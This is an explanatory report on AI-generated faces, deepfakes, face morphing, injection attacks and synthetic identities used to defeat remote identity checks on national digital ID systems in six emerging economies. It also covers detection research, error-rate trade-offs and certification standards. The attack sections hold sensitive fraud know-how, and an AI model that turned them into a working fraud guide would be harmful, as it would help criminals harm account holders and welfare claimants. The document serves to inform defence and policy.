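# Generative AI fraud and national digital ID systems in emerging economies

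## How national digital ID and remote identity checks work

A national digital ID system gives each resident a unique number linked to a record in a government database, the national ID register. The record usually contains a name, date of birth and address, and often a photograph of the face, fingerprints or iris scans. Banks, phone companies and welfare offices use the register to check whether customers are who they claim to be. More and more of them do this remotely. The customer takes a selfie on a phone, and software decides whether the face matches the record. Generative AI, software that produces new images, video and sound, can now make faces good enough to pass some of these checks.

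India runs the largest such register. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), about 1.34 billion people hold a live Aadhaar, the 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues, and organisations have checked identities against the register more than 170 billion times. Vietnam, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa also have registers, though some are far from complete. All six are emerging economies, which here means middle-income countries still extending formal banking and state services to their whole population.

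### Getting into the register

Enrolment usually happens in person. An official or licensed agent checks the applicant's proof of identity, enters their details, photographs their face and scans their fingerprints, and in some countries their irises. Indonesia's file on each person has more than 30 data elements (Parjiati and Martina, 2026, *Workforce-Age Group to Make Up 69 Percent of Indonesia's Population in 2025*). Nigeria's National Identity Management Commission (NIMC) licenses private firms to take biometrics (Tech Economy, *NIMC launches ward level enrollment to hit 180m NIN milestone*). In February 2026 it also began a drive to offer free registration in all 8,809 of the country's wards (Odoh, 2026, *NIMC Enrolment Hits Over 140m In Three Years*). In South Africa, bank branches now take applications for the Smart ID card. Home affairs minister Leon Schreiber told parliament that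 167 branches had joined within eight weeks and that an application could take as little as five minutes (*Home Affairs Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*).

Every later identity check relies on the record created at enrolment. If an impostor enrols their own face under another person's name, later face matches will accept the impostor and reject the real person. Using thousands of enrolment agents brings in people who live far from a government office, but it also creates more points at which a false record can enter the system.

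### One face against one record, or against all of them

A face match compares two images to decide whether they show the same person. Software turns each image into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. It scores how similar the lists are and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine users.

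A bank checking whether a face matches the record under a particular number makes one comparison. An enrolment office checking whether a person already has a number must search the entire register, and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. Suppose, for illustration, that two strangers wrongly match once in a million comparisons. The bank's check then accepts a random stranger one time in a million, while a search of Aadhaar's 1.34 billion records produces an average of about 1,340 false matches per applicant. If a match also requires a second trait, such as an iris, with the same error rate and independent errors, the expected number falls to roughly 0.001. This is a good reason for a large register to take fingerprints and irises at enrolment, even if a bank will later check only the face.

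The search for existing registrations stops one person from holding two numbers. *Tinubu Has Given NIMC Until End Of 2026 To Enrol Every Nigerian* (Akhimien, 2026) reports that the head of NIMC has described Nigeria's National Identification Number (NIN) as a unique identifier under which each person registers only once. Whether that holds depends on how well the search detects repeat registrations.

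A remote check normally compares a selfie with one picture of the person the applicant claims to be. This is fast and works well against random strangers, but it does not detect one person applying under several names. A fraudster can pass ten checks under ten names if each selfie resembles the picture the bank compares it with.

### A remote check from start to finish

Anti-money-laundering laws require banks to carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks. The electronic, remote version, called e-KYC, lets a person open a bank account from home. Lenders and phone companies use it as well.

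The user starts by claiming an identity. She may type in her ID number, photograph her card, or hold a card with a chip against the phone so that the app can read it. The number leads to a record in the register. The chip carries data that the state has digitally signed, so the app can detect a swapped photograph. A picture of the card is weaker evidence than the chip because a forger can fake it.

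Next she takes a selfie, and the app runs a liveness check to test whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. It may ask her to blink or turn her head, or examine the image for traces of a screen, a sheet of paper or a mask. Attackers try to beat this check by showing the camera something fake or by feeding the software false video in place of the camera's.

The face match comes next, and its reliability depends heavily on the source of the image compared with the selfie. If the bank uses the photograph on an uploaded card, a forger can put the same AI-generated face on the card and in the selfie, and the two will match very well even if no such person exists. If the image comes from the register or from a signed chip, the forger has to imitate one particular enrolled person. South Africa's new online visa system takes its reference picture from a document but adds other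 checks. Schreiber describes software that examines 40 features of the passport, tests the applicant's selfie for liveness and matches it with the passport photograph. Border staff then use facial recognition on the traveller who arrives, a step that an online bank does not have.

Last, the bank receives the result of the identity check. In India, only organisations that UIDAI has admitted may request one. An Authentication User Agency learns whether the details match, while a KYC User Agency also receives information such as the customer's name and address. The customer must consent. The Ministry of Electronics & IT told parliament that the agency keeps a log of the check for two years, but that no organisation may keep the biometric data. This rule limits what a thief can steal from a bank, but it also means the bank has no face image from the Aadhaar check to review if a customer later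 denies having opened the account. After receiving the result, the bank runs its own checks, for instance against sanctions lists, and decides whether to accept the customer.

Aadhaar can verify a person by face, fingerprint, iris scan, personal details or a one-time code that UIDAI sends to the holder's phone. Face checks rose from 60.4 million in August 2024 to 186 million in August 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI records 221 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in August 2025* (2025). Their share of all Aadhaar checks grew from about 3 percent to about 8 percent. Vietnam's official identity app, VNeID, combines face recognition with a one-time code, a trusted device and a link to the national population database, according to VCCI (2026), the country's chamber of commerce and industry. A fraudster with a convincing fake face would still need the victim's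 phone or codes.

### The four points at which a face may be checked

The same few steps can occur at four different moments, and a successful fake does different damage at each.

A fake that passes at enrolment creates a false record that every later check will confirm. One that passes when an account is opened gives a criminal somewhere to receive money, or a loan that somebody else will have to repay. Some banks also check a customer's face before approving a payment, and a fake that passes this check lets a criminal empty an existing account. Some Vietnamese banks now require the check for large transfers by young companies, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam nears universal digital ID as biometric fraud controls tighten*.

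The fourth moment is a change to the record, which is easy to overlook because no money moves. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) notes that Aadhaar's app lets holders update their mobile number and address without visiting a service centre. One-time codes go to that mobile number, so anyone who replaces it receives the victim's codes from then on and can use them at any organisation that accepts a code as proof of identity. One fake at this point may therefore be more useful to a thief than many at the others.

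### Why governments require the check, and why one register raises the stakes

The oldest reason for identity checks is to prevent money laundering. Criminals need accounts that can't be traced to them, and compulsory checks make such accounts harder to open. This is why Vietnam has checked bank customers on such a large scale. By late June 2026, its banks had compared 162.9 million customer records with biometric data from chip cards or VNeID, according to Biometric Update. That number exceeds the country's population because one person can be a customer of several banks.

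Governments also use digital ID to check welfare claims. In India, more than 3,100 benefit schemes and over 360 public services use Aadhaar, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). The ministry credits the system with eliminating duplicate and ineligible claims. It does not report how many genuine claimants the same checks turned away, although Indian law entitles them to prove their identity by other means. Brazil requires welfare recipients who have never given biometrics to obtain the new national identity card by the end of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil reveals timeline for mandatory biometrics registration, CIN card issuance*.

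Remote identity checks can serve villages that have phones but no bank branch, and people with no passport, payslip or utility bill can open an account with an ID number and a face scan. UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, credits Aadhaar with letting people establish trust remotely and very cheaply, IANS reports.

Digital ID systems work better when everybody uses the same register. The state pays for enrolment once, and each additional bank or ministry can connect at little extra cost. More than 600 organisations now use Aadhaar, sending about 100 million checks a day, and UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million. At today's volume, a 1 percent failure rate would mean a million failed attempts a day, though one person may account for several of them.

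In South Africa, government departments, the social grants agency and financial firms all check fingerprints and faces against the National Population Register, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs upgrades critical digital verification system* (2025). TechCentral reported in March 2025 that the service had often been slow or down for several years, and that users said up to half of their queries failed. A fault in one department's computers could therefore delay both social grants and bank accounts. After an upgrade, the department reported an error rate below 1 percent, but that figure came from its own tests, before it had moved all users to the new system.

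In *Cyber Threat Observatory for National Identity Systems*, a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Awudu, Hooper and colleagues (2025) call AI-assisted identity fraud a systemic risk that reaches every service relying on a shared ID system. They consider poorer countries especially exposed because security controls and regulators there tend to be weaker. This is more a plausible argument than a measured finding, since the report's headline growth figure, a rise of over 500 percent in three years in identities invented by criminals, comes from Britain.

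Some countries keep identity data in several databases. In Brazil, the electoral court, driver-licensing authority and federal police each hold biometrics, and in 2025 such databases covered 150 million people, according to Folha do Progresso's *Com biometria obrigatória para acesso a benefícios sociais, governo quer acelerar emissão*. The new identity card, the CIN, is meant to simplify this by using the CPF taxpayer number as everyone's single identifier. By August 2026, states had issued almost 61 million cards, at 2.7 million a month, and a federal biometric matching service was still in testing, according to the minutes in CEFIC's *Memória de Reunião* (2026). At that pace, the remaining 150 million or so Brazilians would have cards in a little under five years, before the government's 2032 deadline. Nigeria has two registers, the NIN database and the banks' own Bank Verification Number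 (BVN) system. The BVN has more than 60 million holders, according to a payments company's chief executive quoted in Anumihe's *Nigeria records 100m NIN, 60m BVN enrolments* (2026). Separate databases prevent one breakdown from stopping all identity checks, but they let fraudsters look for the weakest.

### The six systems

Official coverage figures need some care, especially Nigeria's. *Nigerian president calls for 95% digital ID coverage by year-end* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that enrolment had reached 142 million by mid-September 2026, but the president's speech that week put it at "approaching 140 million", according to Odoh. Either figure is about 60 percent of a population of roughly 240 million. Enrolment was 136 million in early July, according to Nairametrics' *NIN enrolment hits 136 million amid NIMC Act 2026 implementation* (2026), so it was growing by under 3 million a month.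 Reaching 95 percent by December would have taken more than 80 million new entries. EUAA's *Availability of state support mechanism for individuals without social network* cites a national statistics bureau finding that only about 40 percent of Nigerians had a number or card by August 2024. Two years of fast enrolment may explain much of the gap between 40 and 60 percent.

Vietnam's population database holds 107 million citizen records, according to VietNamNet's *VNeID*, but only 71.5 million people had activated a VNeID account by July 2026, as reported in the Ministry of Public Security's *MPS holds first-half press conference* (2026). The rest cannot use the VNeID app to prove who they are.

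| Country | Register | Approximate coverage | Biometrics held | Who may query it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Aadhaar | 1.34 billion live holders (March 2026) | Fingerprints, irises, face | Public and private bodies that UIDAI has admitted |
| Vietnam | National Population Database, with the VNeID app | 107 million records; 71.5 million active app accounts (2026) | Fingerprints, face; irises since 2024 | Ministries and provinces; banks, through VNeID |
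| Indonesia | SIAK, the population administration system | 206 million with biometrics, of 211 million who must hold an ID card (March 2026) | Fingerprints, irises, face | Public bodies and companies with an access agreement |
| Brazil | CIN card and CPF number, beside older databases | Almost 61 million cards (August 2026); 150 million people in older databases (2025) | Fingerprints, face | Public services; companies, through matching services that state bodies sell |
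| Nigeria | NIN database, beside the banks' BVN | 142 million NINs (September 2026); over 60 million BVNs (July 2026) | Fingerprints, face | Government agencies, banks, phone companies |
| South Africa | National Population Register | Population of about 63 million, of whom 16 million still use the old green ID book (2026) | Fingerprints, face | Government departments, free of charge; financial firms, for a fee |

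## How AI-generated faces and documents attack an identity check

A remote identity check combines a face match with a liveness check, and simple impersonation attempts tend to pass one and fail the other. An impostor who holds a stolen ID photo up to the camera is showing the right face, but the photo cannot blink. If they show their own face instead, they can blink on request but won't match the ID.

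*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) defines the identity check using two functions. The face match, FV, takes two images and returns Verified or NotVerified. The liveness check, LD, takes the customer's video and returns Detected or NotDetected. The customer passes only if FV returns Verified and LD returns Detected.

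An attacker who has a document with a victim's photograph, x, can use a deepfake generator, G, to turn it into live video, G(x), in which the victim's face moves as the attacker moves. FV returns Verified because G(x) and x appear to show the same person. LD returns Detected because G can reproduce any movement as soon as the app requests it. The same fake passes both tests, and the attacker made it from the photograph the bank relies on. Using the picture from the national register for the comparison instead would not help much, since it shows the same victim.

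Attackers can make such a video in two ways. A face swap covers the attacker's face with the victim's and often leaves visible seams where the new face meets the old head. Face reenactment animates a picture of the victim with somebody else's expressions. Amada and colleagues note that detectors that look for an inconsistent identity do well against swaps but struggle with reenactment, because the animated picture shows the same person throughout.

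The formal model assumes a generator that works perfectly in real time. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools discussed or advertised on darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could also feed the result into a live check. These figures come from the tools' own websites and manuals rather than from tests, so some sellers may have exaggerated. The sample is also more than 18 months old, and the report predicted that quality would rise quickly.

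Fraudsters can prepare deepfakes in advance if an identity check accepts recorded video. Awudu and colleagues describe an unnamed Southeast Asian financial technology company that accepted such video, where a fraud ring used deepfakes to create hundreds of false customers in early 2024 to launder money. They also cite an experiment in which deepfake videos got past face recognition more than 80 percent of the time when there was no robust liveness check.

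### Through the camera or around it

In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's feed with other video, which the app receives as if it were live. Fraudsters can use the same face swap in either attack.

A screen or sheet of paper held up to a phone has glare, edges and a flat surface, which software can look for. Injected video may have none of these, so to catch it the bank has to establish that the video came from a real camera on a phone nobody has tampered with. Neither attack alters the bank's own software, so Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, place deepfake attacks on KYC among the threats to financial AI that arise after a system has gone into use.

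The World Economic Forum's researchers also reviewed eight injection tools, and most had trouble with timing. When an app asks for a randomly chosen movement, a prerecorded clip cannot respond and a live stream may respond late. The researchers judged that most of the tools could not reliably beat modern checks that combine random prompts with tests of the app's integrity. They still expected injection to increase as more companies adopt prompts, probably because prompts defeat the simpler photo and replay attacks first.

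### Forged cards and invented people

The bank asks for an ID card before the selfie, and an image generator can produce a picture of a card with any name and face on it. That picture is enough if the bank compares the selfie with the photo on the card. If the bank also looks up the ID number and gets back only text, such as a name and date of birth, the fraudster needs a real person's details but can still use an invented face.

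A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and false details, such as a real ID number combined with a false face and address. This combination suits loan fraud because the number's owner may not learn of the loan until a lender demands repayment.

The damage is worse if the invented person gets into the national register, because later checks will confirm the false record. Awudu and colleagues cite reports that such registrations have surged in Nigeria, where they are linked to SIM card fraud and mobile-money scams, and in South Africa, where they are linked to fraudulent passports. They give no figures for either country, so the scale is hard to judge.

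### One picture that matches two people

Face morphing also corrupts the record, but it uses photographs of two real people, which software blends into one image that resembles both. If that image becomes the reference picture, either person can pass later checks without a disguise. A liveness check won't stop them, because a live person is in front of the camera.

Geometry explains why one picture can match two people. Many systems treat the list of numbers for each photograph as an arrow and score two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Identical images score 1, while photographs of two strangers score about 0 because their arrows are roughly at a right angle. An ideal morph of the two strangers has an arrow halfway between theirs, 45 degrees from each, so it scores about 0.71 against both.

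Genuine users do not score 1 either, because lighting, age and camera angle change a face. Suppose a new photograph of the real holder typically scores 0.8 against the old one. The morph would then score about 0.57 (0.71 × 0.8) against a new photograph of either person, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both people. A threshold of 0.6 would stop them but would also reject more genuine users. These numbers are illustrative, and actual morphs are less exact than this.

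The fraudster still has to get the morph on file. That is difficult if an honest official photographs the applicant, and much easier if applicants supply their own photo or the person running the enrolment is taking part in the fraud.

### Nigeria's 2025 university entrance examination

Nigeria's Joint Admissions and Matriculation Board (JAMB) runs an entrance examination for about two million candidates, who register in advance at accredited computer centres. Staff there take all ten of a candidate's fingerprints, which the candidate has to match at the examination hall, according to Nairametrics' *JAMB discontinues UTME mop up insists on biometrics for examination* (2022). Registration also includes a photograph.

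JAMB (2025) described how cheats had corrupted both the photographs and the fingerprints in candidates' records. Some used AI to blend a candidate's photograph with that of an impersonator, often a current undergraduate. Others registered several people's fingerprints under one candidate, which would let a hired test-taker pass the fingerprint scan.

In August 2025 the board set up a committee under Jake Epelle, founder of The Albino Foundation, BusinessDay reports. Acheme's *JAMB Committee Recommends AI to Tackle Exam Infractions* says the committee documented 4,251 cases of "finger blending", 1,878 false declarations of albinism and 190 AI-assisted face morphs. TheCable's *Probe uncovers 4,251 finger print manipulations, 192 AI-driven impersonations in 2025 UTME* gives the last figure as 192.

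The total, 6,319, has since been misinterpreted. Awudu and colleagues, citing a newspaper report, present more than 6,000 cases as AI-assisted morphing and finger blending. But that report, The Guardian Nigeria's *AI-assisted image morphing, finger blending among 6,000 exam fraud cases*, gives the same breakdown as Acheme, in which face morphs make up 3 percent.

The real share could be higher, because some of the albinism claims probably involved morphing. JAMB's registrar, Is-haq Oloyede, said in the board's bulletin of 30 June 2025 that the blended pictures had odd features and that cheats declared albinism so that officials would not look at them too critically. The Guardian Nigeria reports a different motive, which was to get the special arrangements for candidates with disabilities. Even if every false declaration hid a blended face, morphs would account for only about a third of the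 cases.

The other two-thirds involved fingerprints and seem to have needed little technology. Many centre operators and registration staff admitted to sharing fingerprints during registration and blamed ignorance or pressure to accommodate more students, BusinessDay reports. Some of the sharing may not have been meant as cheating. In a separate case, registration officers at 178 centres had added one of their own fingerprints to complete a candidate's record, and the board cancelled 817 registrations, according to TheCable. Oloyede thought some of those candidates were naive. They had told the board that their own finger was "hot" and that the officer had offered his.

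The committee also found numerous people with more than one National Identification Number, which Nigeria's register is meant to prevent.

The board is now changing where the reference picture comes from. Candidates will take a live face check through an app, and NIMC, which runs the national register, will tell the board whether it accepts their claimed identity, according to Ezeh (2026), in *JAMB introduces facial scan, to phase out fingerprint for UTME*. Under this arrangement, a centre should gain nothing by blending the photograph on the board's own form unless NIMC's records contain the same blend. The board will keep fingerprint checks for two to three years before phasing them out. After that, an impostor will have to pass only the face check, though in a hall with staff and security cameras.

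### What became cheaper, and what fraudsters still need

Fraudsters can now buy much of this ready-made. The security firm Group-IB found sellers asking $10 to $50 for a deepfake image service, up to $15 for a synthetic identity, and $1,000 to $10,000 to rent face-swapping software, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. Group-IB sells fraud protection, and the prices don't show whether the products work. The firm collected just over 300 posts mentioning terms such as "deepfake" and "KYC" between 2022 and September 2025, or about seven a month. Either the open market is small or most of the trade happens where researchers can't see it.

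The buyer needs little skill because the seller supplies the finished image. About 11 of the 17 face-swapping tools in the World Economic Forum's review were for entertainment, social media and other creative uses rather than crime.

Low prices also make repeated attempts worthwhile. If each fake has a one-in-50 chance of getting through, 50 independent tries have a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). This works only if the bank fails to connect the attempts, so fraudsters try to make them appear to come from different phones and places. Biometric Update reports that one financial institution recorded 8,065 injection attempts on its loan applications in eight months of 2025, but the count does not show how many succeeded.

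The fake face is only one part of the scheme. To impersonate a real customer, the fraudster also needs that customer's photograph and details. The Southeast Asian ring had bought stolen personal data for its false accounts. Corrupting an enrolment record usually takes an insider. In Nigeria, syndicates colluded with the centres that registered candidates, and Nairametrics reports that police questioned 80 suspects.

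Criminals also need accounts to receive stolen money, so they recruit money mules, people who let others move money through their accounts. Deepfakes may reduce the need for mules by helping fraudsters open accounts under other names, though someone must still get the money out before the bank freezes it.

Other parts of a scheme can expose it even when the picture looks convincing. Oloyede said JAMB had never before had as many as 100 candidates with albinism in a year. In 2025 it had 1,787, and a single centre had registered 450 of them. One of the people arrested then explained how the scheme worked.

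## How liveness checks detect fakes, and whom they wrongly reject

The missed-attack rate, or attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), is the share of fakes that a liveness check accepts. The wrongful rejection rate, or bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine users it turns away. The two are easy to confuse, and Entrust's *Is AI outsmarting you?* (2026), a paper from a company that sells identity checks, mistakenly gives BPCER as the name for missed fraud.

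### One threshold, two errors

Like a face match, a liveness check compares a score with a threshold that the operator sets. A higher liveness score usually means a stronger suspicion of a fake, so lowering the threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more real people. Better software can reduce both errors, but with any given software, the operator can reduce one only by increasing the other.

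When fakes are rare, a liveness check can reject far more genuine users than fakes. India's Aadhaar system handled 193.6 million face authentications in July 2025, according to Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions*. The announcement gives no error rates, so suppose that 1 attempt in 10,000 is fake, and that the check misses 10 percent of fakes and rejects 1 percent of genuine attempts. At that volume, the check would let through about 1,940 fakes and reject about 1.94 million genuine attempts. Fewer than 1 in 100 rejections would involve a fake.

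Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which halves missed fakes to 5 percent and doubles wrongful rejections to 2 percent. The check then stops about 970 more fakes and wrongly rejects another 1.94 million people, or roughly 2,000 people for each extra fake stopped.

That ratio depends mostly on how rare fakes are. If 1 attempt in 100 were fake, the same change would refuse only about 20 people for each extra fake stopped. A strict threshold therefore makes more sense for transactions that fraudsters target heavily than for millions of routine welfare checks. These figures also count every attempt as a different person, but many people would try again and succeed, so the harm depends on whether the app allows a retry or offers another way to prove identity.

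### Gesture challenges

Some apps ask the user to perform a randomly chosen action, such as turning their head, smiling or covering part of their face. Unlike a recorded video, a live face swap can perform this action because it copies the movements of the person behind it. The action helps against a live swap mainly by creating flaws in the fake that image-analysis software can detect.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, measured how much asking users to perform gestures helps detect fakes. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with somebody else's face. Two publicly available programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion, swapped the faces in real time, and a virtual camera, software that other programs recognize as a webcam, injected the resulting video. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to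 nine gestures in random order.

The researchers scored the detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores across the gestures. They had not trained the detector on either face-swapping program.

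Turning or leaning the head raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.927 against DeepFaceLive and from 0.910 to 0.943 against FaceFusion, though with so few people these gains could be due to chance. Smiling and other expressions made little difference. Covering part of the face with a hand lowered the AUC against FaceFusion from 0.910 to 0.840, probably because FaceFusion was running with a setting that leaves objects in front of the face untouched. The researchers did not repeat the test with the setting off. Banks may need to retest their gestures whenever the face-swapping tools change.

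The fakes also took longer to complete a gesture, typically 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion, against 3.1 for genuine users. Part of that delay came from the computer producing the face swap, so a faster computer might shorten it. An elderly user who needs an extra second would look like an attacker on this measure.

With everything combined, the system missed 2 of the 72 fakes, or 2.8 percent, and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11.1 percent. These counts are so small that, even if every session were independent, 4 rejections in 36 would be consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 26 percent. The researchers also left out sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were, so the figures omit the slowest users.

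The volunteers were aged 24 to 51, came from one broad ethnic group, and sat in daylight in front of a webcam, so the experiment can't show how often the system would reject a 70-year-old using a cheap phone in a dim room. Some people cannot perform a requested movement, which is why acid-attack survivors challenged blink requirements in India's Supreme Court.

### Image analysis and the registered photo

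Passive image analysis searches the video for seams, glare and other traces that fakes leave, without requiring the user to do anything. It is quick and does not reject people for being unable to move, but it learns from known fakes and tends to do worse on new ones.

Poor picture quality also makes deepfake detectors less accurate. Amada and colleagues trained a detector called SBI, which examines single frames, on a collection of Korean deepfakes. Its AUC was 0.954 on other videos from that collection and 0.837 on a separate set of celebrity face swaps. When the researchers heavily blurred the celebrity videos, the AUC fell by another 0.29 to about 0.55, barely better than chance.

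Their own detector also uses the customer's registered photo. It converts the photo and each video frame into lists of numbers, as a face match does, and subtracts one list from the other. A second program examines how the difference changes from frame to frame, because a deepfake's identity tends to fluctuate in ways that a real face's does not. On the clear celebrity videos, this detector was weaker than SBI, with an AUC of 0.758, but heavy blur lowered its AUC by only 0.043. It could be the better choice for a bank whose customers have poor cameras.

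This method relies on the registered photo being genuine, so it is much less useful against a forged card that carries the same AI-generated face as the selfie. A bank that receives only a yes or no from the register cannot use the method, because the comparison requires the photo itself. The test was also easier than real use, since the researchers took each "registered" picture from another video of the same person instead of an old ID card. They reported AUC but no missed-attack or wrongful rejection rates, so a bank could not tell from the results how many genuine customers it would reject.

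### Checking the camera and the phone

Image analysis looks at what the video shows. Other defences look at where it came from, which matters most for injection attacks.

Virtual-camera detection tests whether a video comes from a physical camera. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at Verigram, an identity-check company in Kazakhstan. A web page requests odd settings from the camera, such as a picture 11 or 3,001 pixels high, and records how the camera responds and how quickly. In one pair of sessions, a real camera took more than 50 times as long as a virtual one to make several of the changes, because it had to adjust hardware.

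The company trained and tested its software on 32,812 sessions, of which 2,812 were attacks. The AUC was above 0.9, which sounds strong, but the results at specific thresholds were much less so:

| Virtual cameras missed (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Even the most lenient of these settings rejects one genuine user in seven. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call the false-alarm rate low, which is inconsistent with their figures. They report that a larger training set improved the results noticeably, and suggest using the test as one layer among several. The test covers only checks that run in a web browser, and it does not detect attackers who replace the video after it has left the camera.

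Phones also record their own movement. Someone taking a selfie raises the phone, holds it fairly steady and lowers it again, whereas a phone on a stand barely moves. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) compared 375 genuine selfies, taken by 30 seated people using the same model of phone, with 35 stand-ins for attacks. In 6 of these the phone lay on a table or mount, in 11 somebody held it in front of another screen, and the other 18 were genuine recordings with the moment of the selfie shifted by a few seconds.

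The method with the lowest missed-attack rate caught all the attacks from stationary phones but missed 18 percent of those from handheld phones and 78 percent of those using shifted recordings, an average of 32 percent across the three types. It rejected 2.4 percent of genuine users. Another method rejected no genuine users but missed 44 percent of the attacks. An accelerometer alone did as well as one combined with a gyroscope and a magnetometer. This helps poorer users, because budget phones usually have an accelerometer but may lack the other two sensors.

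An attacker can defeat the motion test by holding a phone normally while software on it replaces the camera's video. This generally requires a "rooted" phone, one whose owner has removed the operating system's restrictions. Device integrity checks look for rooting and for emulators, which are programs that simulate a phone on a computer. Entrust warns that attackers' software can imitate legitimate devices convincingly, and recommends checking customers in an app instead of a browser. An app can generally inspect a phone more closely than a web page can.

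A stronger defence would have the camera sign each picture cryptographically, so that the bank could detect a substitute. European biometrics experts consider this possible but doubt it will become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Strict integrity rules could also lock out honest people whose phones are old or run unofficial software, and they would not stop a fraudster from pointing a genuine phone at a screen.

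Requiring customers to pass every test reduces missed attacks but increases wrongful rejections. If a bank combined the Czech gesture system with the virtual-camera test at its most lenient setting, and the two made errors independently, about 0.3 percent of fakes would pass both, but about 24 percent of genuine users would fail at least one. Rantahalvari and colleagues suggest using a weak signal such as motion as additional evidence for rejection or to trigger an extra check.

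### Reading the chip in an ID card

The app reads an ID card's chip over a short-range radio link and uses the issuing state's public key to confirm that nobody has altered the signed data. This defeats forged cards and provides a clean picture for the face match, which should also reduce wrongful rejections.

Reading the card's chip confirms that the photo is authentic, but not that the person in front of the camera is the cardholder, so a thief with the card can still use a deepfake. The method also requires a card with a chip and a phone that can read it, and many cheap phones cannot. Vietnam's banks can use this method because the national card has a chip.

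### Who writes the tests and who runs them

The terms APCER and BPCER come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It explains how to test a system against fakes shown to a camera, but does not cover injection.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), known as CEN/TS 18099, to cover that gap, and replaced it with a new edition in 2026. Laboratories using the new edition must also test whether a product accepts genuine users. It doesn't cover presentation attacks, so products still need testing under the presentation attack standard. In July 2026 Biometric Update described it as the only formal injection specification in operation. An ISO group of biometrics and information-security experts is using it as the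 starting text for a worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 25456, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. A separate European standard already requires injection testing, but it applies to services such as electronic signatures in Europe, not to lenders in cities such as Lagos or Jakarta.

Pass marks can come from a certification scheme, such as the one the FIDO Alliance runs for remote face checks. The alliance is an industry association best known for standards that replace passwords. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which contains the scheme's rules, lists editors from Amazon, Clarkson University and iProov, which sells a certified product. FIDO accredits, audits and trains the laboratories, but a company that wants a certificate chooses and hires the one that tests its product, according to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification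 FAQ*.

Four organisations test face checks for FIDO: Ingenium Biometrics, TÜV Informationstechnik, BixeLab and Fime. Fime has two accredited laboratories, one in Taiwan and one serving Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance IDV Certification Program accredits Fime testing labs*. None of the four appears to have an accredited laboratory in India, Vietnam, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria or South Africa. Regulators in those countries can still rely on the certificates, and Vietnam has included certification in its rules for banks.

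The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) sets the current pass marks. A laboratory tries 14 types of fake based on 15 people. The product may accept up to 7 percent of any one type but must accept less than 4 percent overall. At a 4 percent acceptance rate, five independent tries, the most FIDO allows, would give an attacker about an 18 percent chance of success. For injection attacks, the company only has to describe its defences, and the laboratory checks the description without attempting an attack.

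To measure wrongful rejections, the laboratory tests at least 25 people at Level 1 and 100 at Level 2. The rejection rate may not exceed 7 percent, or 5 percent at Level 2 if the product reads the photo from a chip. FIDO advertises at least 10,000 tests per product, but these come from repeated attempts by that small group and comparisons among its members. If none of 25 people is rejected, the laboratory can conclude with 80 percent confidence only that the true rejection rate is below 6.4 percent (1.61 ÷ 25). At Aadhaar's July 2025 volume, a 6.4 percent rate would mean about 12 million refusals a month.

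The certified products do much better than the limits:

| Company | Laboratory | Level | Genuine users rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Point | BixeLab | 1 | 0.00% | 1.11% of simpler types, 0.36% of harder ones |
| iProov | Ingenium | 1 | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Veriff | Ingenium | 2 | 0.81% | 0.90% |
| Aware | BixeLab | 1 | 3.60% | 1.05% |
| Candour | TÜV Informationstechnik | 1 | 4.40% | 1.76% |

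### Cheap phones and the faces in the test

FIDO's rules require test participants who know the system, have had a chance to practise and want to succeed, so they are not typical customers. The company names the environment its product is meant for, and conditions that cause more rejections "will not necessarily be evaluated". A certificate is therefore weak evidence of how well the product works for a first-time user in poor light.

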